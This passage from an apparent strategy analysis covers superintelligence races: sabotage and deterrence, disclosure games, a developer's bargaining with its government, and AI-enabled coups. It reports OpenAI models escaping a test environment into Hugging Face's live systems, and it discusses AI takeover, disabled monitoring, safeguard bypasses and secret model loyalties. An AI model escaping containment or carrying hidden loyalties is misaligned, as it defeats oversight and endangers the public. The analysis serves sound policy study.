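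### What is left once the leader has superintelligence

Proponents designed MAIM to stop superintelligence from being built, so its main trigger has already passed once superintelligence exists. A laggard would need new triggers, such as the leader working on a more powerful successor or using the system to make weapons. It would also be demanding that the leader give something up, which strategists call compellence rather than deterrence. They usually consider compellence harder because the target has to back down in public and can't pretend it never meant to act.

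The leader could disperse its system quickly. Suppose it keeps working copies at several sites, and the laggard has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The laggard's chance of disabling all of them is 59 percent if there are five and 12 percent if there are 20. On average, the laggard would still destroy 90 percent of the leader's computing power. That might delay a successor by many months, so the laggard could still credibly threaten to slow the leader down, even though it could no longer expect to take superintelligence away from the leader.

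A superintelligence could also find and repair weaknesses in the leader's defences. It might repair software within days, but power supplies and large buildings would stay exposed for much longer. Delaney suggests that a laggard might only have to claim that it had tampered with the system, since operators who couldn't rule this out might not dare to use it for military work. This threat might still work after superintelligence has been invented.

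Sabotage could also make a takeover more likely. Operators under attack might copy the system to poorly supervised sites, skip safety checks, or let it run its own defence because people were too slow. Damage to a data centre could also disable the monitoring but leave the system running. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10 percent if nobody attacks, zero if sabotage succeeds and 20 percent if it fails. Sabotage then reduces the risk only if it is more than 50 percent likely to succeed. This danger would be much smaller if a failed attack came before superintelligence existed, because the system would still be unfinished.

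If the leader is already losing control of its AI, its rivals' ability to disable the system might be the last safeguard, and the leader might even ask them to use it. The leader and its rivals could prepare for this without agreeing about anything else, although the leader would be reluctant to reveal where its system was most vulnerable.

If sabotage stopped working, a laggard could threaten something other than the leader's AI, an option that Hendrycks and colleagues also consider. In the table above, when sabotage has a 10 percent chance of working, deterring the leader takes a further loss of 60 even if it is offered an agreement worth 3, because it would suffer that loss only if the sabotage succeeded. A threat against other assets does not depend on sabotage succeeding. If the leader counts a nuclear strike on its cities as a loss of 50, a 12 percent chance of one would be enough to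 deter it. But this is ordinary nuclear deterrence applied to a new demand, and it would be credible only if the laggard cared enough about the leader's next system to risk its own cities. A laggard without nuclear weapons would have to rely on trade, supplies or allies.

### Protection, punishment and reassurance

MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, has the opposite aim of preventing attacks on AI. His three approaches are protection (which deterrence theorists call denial), threats of punishment, and reassurance.

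To make sabotage fail, which is deterrence by denial, a state can intercept attacks, hide or harden its facilities, or keep spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist the loss of efficiency unless they're convinced they need the protection.

Punishment may be cheaper for a state that already has powerful armed forces. Precise red lines make retaliation more credible, but they also show an opponent how far it can safely go. A state relying on punishment wants its enemy to fear that an attack on a data centre will escalate. Mueller notes that a state can make escalation look more likely by placing its AI facilities near civilians. MAIM's proponents recommend the opposite because they want such an attack to stay limited.

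Reassurance could include joint development, exchanges of technology or openness about the leader's plans. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States show its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if its AI gave it the power to. Even a modest increase in their confidence about this might be enough to keep them from going to war. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China also promise not to attack each other's AI.

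These approaches can conflict. A leader that is well protected can't also reassure a laggard by staying vulnerable. If the leader shares technology to calm the laggard, it may help the laggard attack, and if it builds forces for retaliation, the laggard may think the leader is preparing to strike. Mueller finds that resilience and the ability to identify an attacker create fewer conflicts, because neither gives a state much new power to harm anyone. He also advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate what its AI can do, but companies trying to attract investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

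### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy builds on this preference. It relies on resilient AI and on counters to rivals' AI-enabled forces. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would try to avoid disaster and keep as many options as possible for afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

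A later RAND report, from July 2026, gives laggards a reason to do the same. In its intermediate scenarios, a country that lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead in the longer competition that followed if it had even a modest advantage in resilience. That advantage would matter more if AI accidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and in the worst cases it might determine whether a state survived.

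During the interval, a laggard would have less hope of successfully sabotaging a resilient leader, and a resilient laggard would have less to fear from leaving the leader alone. Neither side would need to know exactly how advanced the other's AI was, which avoids much of the observability problem. But resilience would not stop a leader from building a more dangerous successor, and a laggard that feared an AI takeover more than domination by the leader would still want some way to intervene. Resilience would also do little to reassure a laggard if the leader really could disarm it.

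Resilience also takes time to build, and a laggard that sees its chance of successful sabotage falling from 50 to 10 percent has a reason to attack before the work is finished. A leader that plans to protect its system this way should therefore do most of the work before it has a superintelligence that rivals would fear.

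## Secrecy and disclosure of a capability lead

Rivals can fear a superintelligence only if they know or suspect that it exists, so a leader that needs time to protect its system might say nothing about it. The leader could also admit that the system exists but hide what it can do, or show what it can do but hide the methods behind it.

| What the leader hides | What hiding it protects against | What the leader gives up |
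|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Attack, seizure, and a rush by rivals to catch up | Deterrence, bargaining power and outside safety checks |
| What it can do | Countermeasures, and attack by rivals who would fear those abilities | Believable threats, and the chance to warn people who could fix a weakness |
| How it was made | Theft and copying | Knowledge it could trade for restraint, and outside checks on its training methods |

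South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret for over a decade. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that it assembled its first in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Its rivals did not race to match it because they did not know how far it had got. But a secret arsenal can't deter anyone. A secret superintelligence would have the same drawback, and no outside expert could test whether it was safe. A company might still choose secrecy to stop its own government from taking the system over.

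Armed forces often have to decide whether to hide what they can do. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes how revealing a secret capability may help a state politically but may make the capability less useful in a war.

A leader that hides its methods makes its system harder to copy, but if it shares nothing, it has less to offer rivals. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. A leader could make such a bargain and still keep the design of its superintelligence secret.

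It is hard to disclose one of these secrets without disclosing another. Any demonstration proves that the system exists, and a rival may start work on something just because it hears that it is possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of its work on Navier–Stokes, a problem in the mathematics of fluids. The company started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

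### A game of announcement and silence

Suppose a strong leader has already used its superintelligence to build defences that would defeat an attack, while a weak leader has the system but could still lose it. Only the leader knows which it is. It either announces that it is strong or stays silent. The rival then concedes (accepts the leader's terms), waits (which includes working on its own system) or attacks. The payoffs are invented, with the leader's number first:

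| | Leader is strong | Leader is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival concedes** | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| **Rival waits** | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **Rival attacks** | 2, −5 | 0, 8 |

The rival does best to concede if it thinks the leader is more than 67 percent likely to be strong, to attack if it thinks the chance is below 20 percent, and to wait otherwise.

Suppose the rival initially puts the chance that the leader is strong at 50 percent, and a leader loses nothing by announcing that it is strong. If the rival believed such announcements, every weak leader would make one too, because it gets 10 if the rival concedes and only 6 if the rival waits. The rival can work this out, so it ignores announcements and waits. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) include this difficulty in a model of cyber deterrence, where a defender can signal its capability only through unverifiable claims that it loses nothing by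 making.

The rival has reason to believe an announcement only if a weak leader would lose more by making it than it would gain from a successful bluff. The more dangerous silence is for the leader, the more a bluff gains, and the larger that loss must be. Suppose a weak leader would lose 5 by staging a demonstration. If the rival waits when it hears nothing, a bluff gains 4, so the demonstration is convincing. If the rival attacks when it hears nothing, a bluff gains 10, and the demonstration proves little, because a weak leader would rather lose 5 than be attacked.

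A rival can learn from a leader's silence when strong leaders are more likely than weak ones to announce their lead. A strong leader might still stay silent if the only convincing way to demonstrate its lead would reveal a method worth more than 4 to it. The table assumes that weak leaders never announce and that the rival initially thinks the leader is 50 percent likely to be strong.

| Share of strong leaders that stay silent | Chance that a silent leader is strong | Rival's response to silence |
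|---|---|---|
| All | 50 percent | Waits |
| Half | 33 percent | Waits |
| One in ten | 9 percent | Attacks |
| None | 0 | Attacks |

The rival attacks a silent leader if fewer than a quarter of strong leaders stay silent. A weak leader is therefore safer when strong leaders stay silent. If developers normally published their test results, a developer that suddenly stopped would attract suspicion, though rivals might not know whether it was hiding a failure or a breakthrough.

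Some costs that would deter a bluff today might not deter one in the period between superintelligence and an AI takeover. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that sums that seem very large now could seem trivial after massive economic growth, so an expensive gesture would prove less.

Real bluffs can also backfire even when they are believed. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The boast took almost no effort, but the US Air Force already thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would give up the race and accept their demands. Instead, the United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4.

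### Proving an ability without losing it

Nuclear tests proved a country's power without using it up. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. Each lost one device and could build more, and neither could do much to protect its cities from the other's weapons. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that nuclear states can display their arsenals fairly openly for this reason, and that this openness helps everyone judge the balance of power.

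An attacker that reveals a cyberweapon to make a threat believable also shows the victim what to repair, so Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyberattacks are better used than threatened. Many of the advantages that superintelligence gives a leader could have the same problem. For example, if the leader learned to find a rival's submarines from data it already had, proving that it could do so would prompt the rival to change its patrols.

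Gartzke and Lindsay are most worried about secret attacks on nuclear command networks. A leader that had disabled its rival's network couldn't reveal this in a crisis, because the rival would fix it. The leader might then push hard because it thought retaliation unlikely, while the rival stood firm, relying on a deterrent that no longer worked. If the rival discovered the damage, it might strike before it lost more, or it might compromise because it had learned that it was weaker than it thought.

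CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the Cold War, is known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. A trick like that would probably work only once, so its owner would have more reason to save it for a massive attack than to threaten anyone with it.

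A leader could partly avoid the problem by proving that it has a result while hiding the method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a full attack of this kind is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and check that it forges signatures on real messages. A leader could even keep the code secret, let its rival choose the messages, and send back only the forged signatures. The rival would learn nothing about the method, although it would stop using the scheme. A subtle speed-up to an attack is harder to prove. Even when a computer has checked the mathematics, experts may have to confirm that the theorem means what it seems to.

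The Belfer Center's *Swaggering in Cyberspace* proposes deliberately revealing a single cyber tactic to an opponent. Such a sacrifice could be a believable signal in the game above, because a leader with 20 equally valuable methods loses a twentieth of them by showing one, while a leader with only one loses everything. But after one demonstration, the rival can't tell whether the leader has 19 methods left or none, so it might demand another.

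Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. The owner of a superintelligence that found new weaknesses faster than rivals could repair them might therefore be less secretive. The owner could also demonstrate something harmless, such as a computer-checked proof of a hard theorem. That would show how intelligent the system was without using up a weapon, but not that the owner could survive an attack.

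### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, which might have helped rivals judge how fast the two companies' models were improving.

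The US government had already hinted at the discoveries on 2 December, when its agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting cryptography "currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*, in The Record). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the warning referred to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The next day, a British official confirmed that the threat was separate from that research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

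Much of this fits the theory, since the companies revealed that the weaknesses existed but hid the details that would have helped an attacker. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had described its attacks openly because they affected no systems in use.

The public couldn't check the December claim and had to rely on other evidence. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had learned of the discovery through classified channels and called it new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expense a company would probably avoid if it had found nothing. The two competitors' signing of the same statement is weaker evidence, since both gain when people think AI is powerful. A rival state would have less reason than the British public to trust a British official,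 but it could watch what the companies and the NSA did.

The announcement also gave people a reason to replace the affected cryptography, as Gartzke and Lindsay would expect. The companies wanted this, but a leader that hoped to use the weaknesses as weapons would have seen it as a loss and had more reason to stay silent. Even after a quick repair, the leader could still read encrypted messages that it had already collected.

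The case involves no decisive lead. Two companies made the discoveries separately, neither has superintelligence, and the replacement standards don't share the weaknesses. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. The case is therefore better evidence of how companies disclose a problem they want fixed than of how a leader would treat an advantage it wanted to keep.

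### Warnings that speed rivals up

Rivals can learn from a developer's safety warning that they are falling behind. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, though Ding notes that it can't be determined from the public record whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule.

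In Ding's model, a laboratory that has found a real danger can prove it publicly or stay silent. A warning lets others protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, which may lead a rival to speed up. Advanced laboratories lose more when that happens, so they stay silent more often.

Paying laboratories to report dangers has a surprising effect. Suppose that 60 percent of laboratories with a danger to report are advanced, and that a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. A rival's acceleration costs an advanced laboratory 4 and a less advanced one 2, while the expense of reporting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. With these invented numbers, Ding's formulas give:

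| Benefit of reporting to the laboratory | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 percent | 15 percent | 50 percent |
| 6 | 15 percent | 22.5 percent | 75 percent |

In both rows, half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, so an official who looked only at who was reporting would miss that each warning had become more likely to speed up the race. Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning less likely to provoke the rival. If a laboratory reports only to reduce the risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings lower that risk even after allowing for the rival's response.

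Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage the rival from investing. A rival that stopped trying to catch up during the interval might consider an attack instead, but the model doesn't include that option.

### How information changes a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know different amounts about one another. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

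e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. The winner uses the technology safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − η, where η measures enmity.

Each state may know no one's capability, only its own, or everyone's. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to help a state win them. A race in which states know no one's capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own, since a state that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners will help it.

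When both states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but abandon safety to win if they are close. If the slightest lead in performance decides the race and η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89 percent when the gap in capability is 0.1, 50 percent when it is 0.45, and zero once it reaches 0.9. On average across all possible gaps, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races, which in the paper's main example (μ = 1.44, η = 0.9) are those with *m* above about 6.

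The historical cases in the paper illustrate the model but hardly test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as a case of private capabilities and a seemingly large gap, and the space race as a case of public capabilities and a small gap. But Khrushchev's boast about missiles and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, came in the same month and involved the same two countries, so it is hard to know which one the Americans were responding to.

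If the leader already has superintelligence, the model best fits the race to build the next system. When the leader is far ahead, the model suggests that revealing the gap would calm both sides. But states in the model can't attack each other or choose what to reveal. In one extension, the loser's system can also contribute to a disaster, as a laggard's could in the period before a takeover. Each side then puts less effort into safety, because the other side shares the benefit but not the burden.

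### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagree about what makes an AI race dangerous. Kreps blames ambiguity, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. She thinks AGI could reduce this uncertainty by simulating how a crisis might unfold and warning leaders how others would interpret their actions.

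Her argument assumes that governments and rival companies can see some signs of progress, such as test results and the scale of training. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is open while its rival is secretive may lose out.

Brundage attributes the danger to speed. He notes that companies once held models back for many months, while the outside testing they now report often lasts days or weeks. The three leading companies' policies also allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to start talking to each other, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

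Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable. The period before AGI that worries Kreps may therefore be short, but even after AGI was invented, a laggard would still have to guess what the leader's system could do and would have little reason to trust a crisis simulation the leader had built.

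The volume's editors think the answer depends on whether Brundage is right about the effects of competition, and on whether competition also makes openness less likely. The Cold War can't settle this, because the rivals gained information and experience at the same time. A crisis exercise could separate the two explanations. Some teams would get accurate information about the rival's system and others only rumours, and half of each group would have a week to respond while the other half had a year. If Kreps is right, well-informed teams should attack less often even when they have only a week. If Brundage is right, the teams with a week should make more dangerous mistakes even when they are well informed.

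Data from companies would also help. If shorter testing leads to more serious faults after release, even among companies that know each other's products well, ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Such a finding would be stronger evidence about accidents than about war.

The missile race is some evidence against Kreps. By 1961 the United States knew it was ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Accurate information either came too late to stop the build-up or wasn't enough to stop it.

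The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests another problem with her advice. They think states that expect fast progress will consider a race more decisive. That makes a fast, open race between close rivals the most dangerous kind. Openness would be safer if the leader were too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, provided the laggard also had no attack likely to work.

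## The developer and its own government

A company that hides its lead from foreign rivals may also hide it from its own government. Although the state has law and force, the developer controls the system and knows what it can do. Economists call this kind of difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) that knows more and wants something different. An employer can usually manage it with contracts and supervision. A host state is in a weaker position because it didn't hire the developer and may not know what to ask for. Mitre advised the US government to plan in advance for a technological surprise or a loss of control.

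The developer has a similar problem with its own AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes this to poor containment, not to any intent by the models. Either way, a state that relies on what a developer tells it will also be misled by the developer's mistakes.

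### A game between a developer and its host state

In a simple version of the game, with invented payoffs, the developer either tells the state about its superintelligence or hides it. If the state knows about the system, it can either seize it or make a deal, such as a contract or regulation the developer can tolerate. After a seizure, the developer either complies or resists, for example by encouraging key staff to leave.

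| What happens | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells, state makes a deal | 6 | 7 |
| Developer tells, state seizes, developer complies | 2 | 8 |
| Developer tells, state seizes, developer resists | 1 | 3 |
| Developer hides and the state never finds out | 8 | 1 |
| Developer hides, and the state finds out and seizes | 0 | 8 |

Such a game can be solved by working backwards from the last decision. After a seizure, the developer gets 2 by complying and 1 by resisting, so it complies. The state expects this and seizes the system, because seizure gives it 8 and a deal gives it 7. The developer therefore expects 2 if it tells the state about the system. If *d* is the chance that the state discovers a hidden system, hiding is worth 8(1 − *d*), so the developer hides unless *d* is at least 75 percent.

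Suppose *d* is 30 percent. Hiding is then worth 5.6 to the developer and leaves the state with 3.1 on average. Both would prefer the deal, but the state can't promise not to seize the system once it knows where it is. This is the same commitment problem that could lead a laggard to attack a leader. If a law barred the state from seizing systems from developers that came forward, telling would be worth 6 to the developer, so it would tell, and the state would get 7 instead of 3.1.

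A developer could also protect itself by making seizure useless. If resisting had a payoff of 3 for the developer, it would resist, and the state would do better to make a deal. When the state isn't sure how the developer will react, it should seize only if it thinks the developer is more than 80 percent likely to comply.

A developer would find it hard to relocate abroad. Model weights can spread around the world within hours, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, but data centres can't be moved that quickly, and the host state can stop staff at the border. A developer that did leave would need a new host state, which could also seize the system.

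### The June 2026 export order

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026 is a partial example of this game. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

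According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models, including competitors', could do what the report described. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government early access to important models, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

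The government never published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chips, but never with such a broad effect. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the export rules suit this purpose. In 2025 the same administration rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to the control list.

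The doubtful legal basis made little practical difference, because Anthropic obeyed the same day. A court might eventually have ruled for the company, but a developer whose lead lasts a few months can't wait long for a judgment.

The case is better evidence about how a government might restrict releases than about whether it would seize a model, because the government limited who could use the models but left the weights with the company. Between the arrival of superintelligence and an AI takeover, the most important uses of a superintelligence might be inside the company, where American employees could keep working under an order like this one.

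The state wasn't a single player either. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its release, but the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary and found it hard to tell whether officials had acted out of fear of the model or dislike of the company. A developer that can't predict how officials will treat it has less reason to share information with them.

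### What officials and evaluators could see in 2026

The game depends heavily on *d*, the chance that the state finds a hidden system. American officials got most of their access through voluntary arrangements. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The White House issued that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence.

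Within weeks, there was disagreement over whether the scheme was voluntary. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice. Another Just Security article had argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory scheme without a basis in statute. But a company that gives in to informal pressure doesn't bring a case for the courts to decide.

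Officials finalised the details of the testing scheme in August but had not released them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models the scheme covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Access was also uneven within the government. CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in June, two months after the company announced the model, and the White House had not yet set clear rules for using it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

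The larger gap is that the 30 days of access come before a release, so they would never begin if a developer built a superintelligence and used it only internally. The developer could ask officials to assess a model still in development, but the order doesn't require it to. If it didn't ask, the state would have to rely on spies, worried employees or signs such as unusual electricity use to learn about the system.

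Outside evaluators depend on the companies too. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined the AI agents that companies were running internally. It relied on models and information that the participating companies provided. For a later investigation of OpenAI's agents, METR planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited it back twice because the initial data were not enough. Evaluators with this access can find dangers that a company has missed, but they would struggle to find a system that the company is hiding.

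Companies sometimes volunteer what they know. Before telling the public, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had discovered. But they wanted help fixing the weaknesses, and neither company had reason to expect the government to take away its models in response.

### When seizure works

The US government ran the Manhattan Project from the start, and no private company has ever had permission to build nuclear weapons, so no company could withhold the bomb from the state. The project's scientists could not withhold it either. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public, but the government owned the uranium, the factories and the finished bombs. Private companies are developing AI, but *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts that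 it will end up under state authority anyway, as other technologies that changed the balance of power have done. That may be right in the long run, but between superintelligence and an AI takeover, a delay of months in establishing that authority could decide who gets to use the system first.

A state that seized an AI company today would get its buildings, chips and weights, but would still need the people who know how to run and improve its systems. Superintelligence could make those people less important. If the system could explain its own workings, train new operators and carry on the research, a seizure that the staff resisted might be worth 7.5 to the state in the game above, instead of 3. The state would then seize the company whether or not the staff resisted.

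Seizure could still destroy much of the value of what the state takes over. If the changeover stopped work for months, the lead over rivals would be lost, just as it would be in a pause. The system might accept instructions only from particular people, and operators who didn't understand it might disable the safeguards or lose control of it. A state that isn't sure it could run the system itself has good reason to keep the developer's staff, and so to bargain with them.

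Katzke and Futerman warn that if a superintelligence gave a country a decisive advantage over other states, it would give the few people controlling it the same advantage over the rest of their country. But the developer starts without an army, and police can reach its offices and power lines. The host state is in some ways a laggard with a much easier target. In the earlier model of a laggard's attack, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the lead is at least 40 percent likely to become decisive. If a seizure by the host state is 95 percent likely to work and the payoffs are unchanged, the threshold falls to 21 percent. A developer therefore has more to fear from its own government than from a foreign one early in the interval.

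The developer could try to become too useful to seize. If the armed forces, tax offices and banks all ran on its system, the state could not take the developer over without risking its own ability to govern. The developer might then get what it wanted by threatening to withdraw its help, long before it had any weapons. A state that wanted to prevent this would have to maintain working alternatives, and pay for them even while the developer's system was cheaper and better.

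### Nationalisation and its substitutes

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how a government that wanted control could take over domestic developers, start its own project or form a partnership with companies. Taking over a company would be expensive, because the US Constitution requires compensation for seized property and Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's private-market value at roughly $1 trillion. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a state project takes so much of the available computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the companies would no longer be independent. This would work better before superintelligence than after, because a company that already had a superintelligence would need far less computing power to run it than to train another.

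Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not keep control of a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control in the name of safety. According to Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, Anthropic's chief executive is also uneasy about private control but prefers joint governance to government control alone.

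Nationalisation would settle who was legally in charge, but it would also give one government both the superintelligence and the army. Whether that is safer than leaving the system with a company depends on what courts, legislators and officials could still refuse to do (see the argument about coups below).

### Competition between developers in one country

Trailing developers in the leader's country could offer the government oversight in return for chips, contracts and protection from spies. The leader would also like protection from theft and attack, but every official it lets in makes it easier for the government to seize control. Trailing developers are therefore likely to welcome the government earlier than the leader does.

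Competitors could also report the leading developer to the government. In the game above, a rival's report raises *d*. If *d* rises from 30 to 80 percent, a developer that would have hidden its system does better to disclose it, even if it expects the state to seize the system. Competitors are good informants because they understand the technology, hire one another's staff and notice when a company stops publishing.

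Competitors also gain if the report is wrong. Amazon, which made the June report, sells Anthropic's models and also makes its own, and there is no evidence that it meant to harm Anthropic. But the episode shows how a report can stop a competitor's sales before anyone outside government has checked it. An 18-day order that also stopped research would remove nearly a third of a two-month lead. A state could discourage opportunistic reports by applying the same test to every developer, since a company that reported a weakness its own models shared would expose itself too.

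Domestic developers could also merge. Two domestic projects, like two rival states' systems, could carry nearly double the takeover risk of one if they failed independently, so a merger could almost halve the risk. The merged company would also have less reason to hurry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that training frontier models at a single cluster with several decision-makers would probably be safer and harder to misuse. Having several decision-makers matters because a merger that left one person in charge would remove the competitors who might have reported him.

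### AI-enabled coups

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working and engineers to keep the power running, and any of these groups can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because AI systems loyal to a few people could do the work of those who might refuse.

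AI could help people seize control of a state in three ways. A leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could give systems a secret loyalty that persisted after the government or army began using them. Or a small group could keep the strongest capabilities to itself and use them to plan a coup, find weaknesses in the state's defences and outmanoeuvre everyone else. The plotters could be a head of state, army officers or a company's executives.

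The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and expose it. Suppose a coup needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 12 percent. If AI replaces all but three of them, it rises to 73 percent. Real refusals aren't independent, because people watch what others do, but this can also help stop a coup, since one public refusal may encourage more. If AI systems with the same training were all willing to help, none of them would start or join such refusals.

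Davidson and colleagues want developers to train systems to refuse help with a coup, whoever asks, and want outside experts to audit them for secret loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities, and no small group to control enough military AI to seize power. Strong internal security would make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model. Katzke and Futerman compare the ideal system to a soldier who refuses illegal orders, though they doubt that developers would have time to build such a system in a race.

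One objection is that these plans assume more physical power than a new superintelligence would have. A few people with excellent software would still face a human army until somebody built enough robots or automated weapons. That makes a purely military coup less likely early in the interval, but the objection applies less to a head of state who already commands the army and needs AI only to replace reluctant officials.

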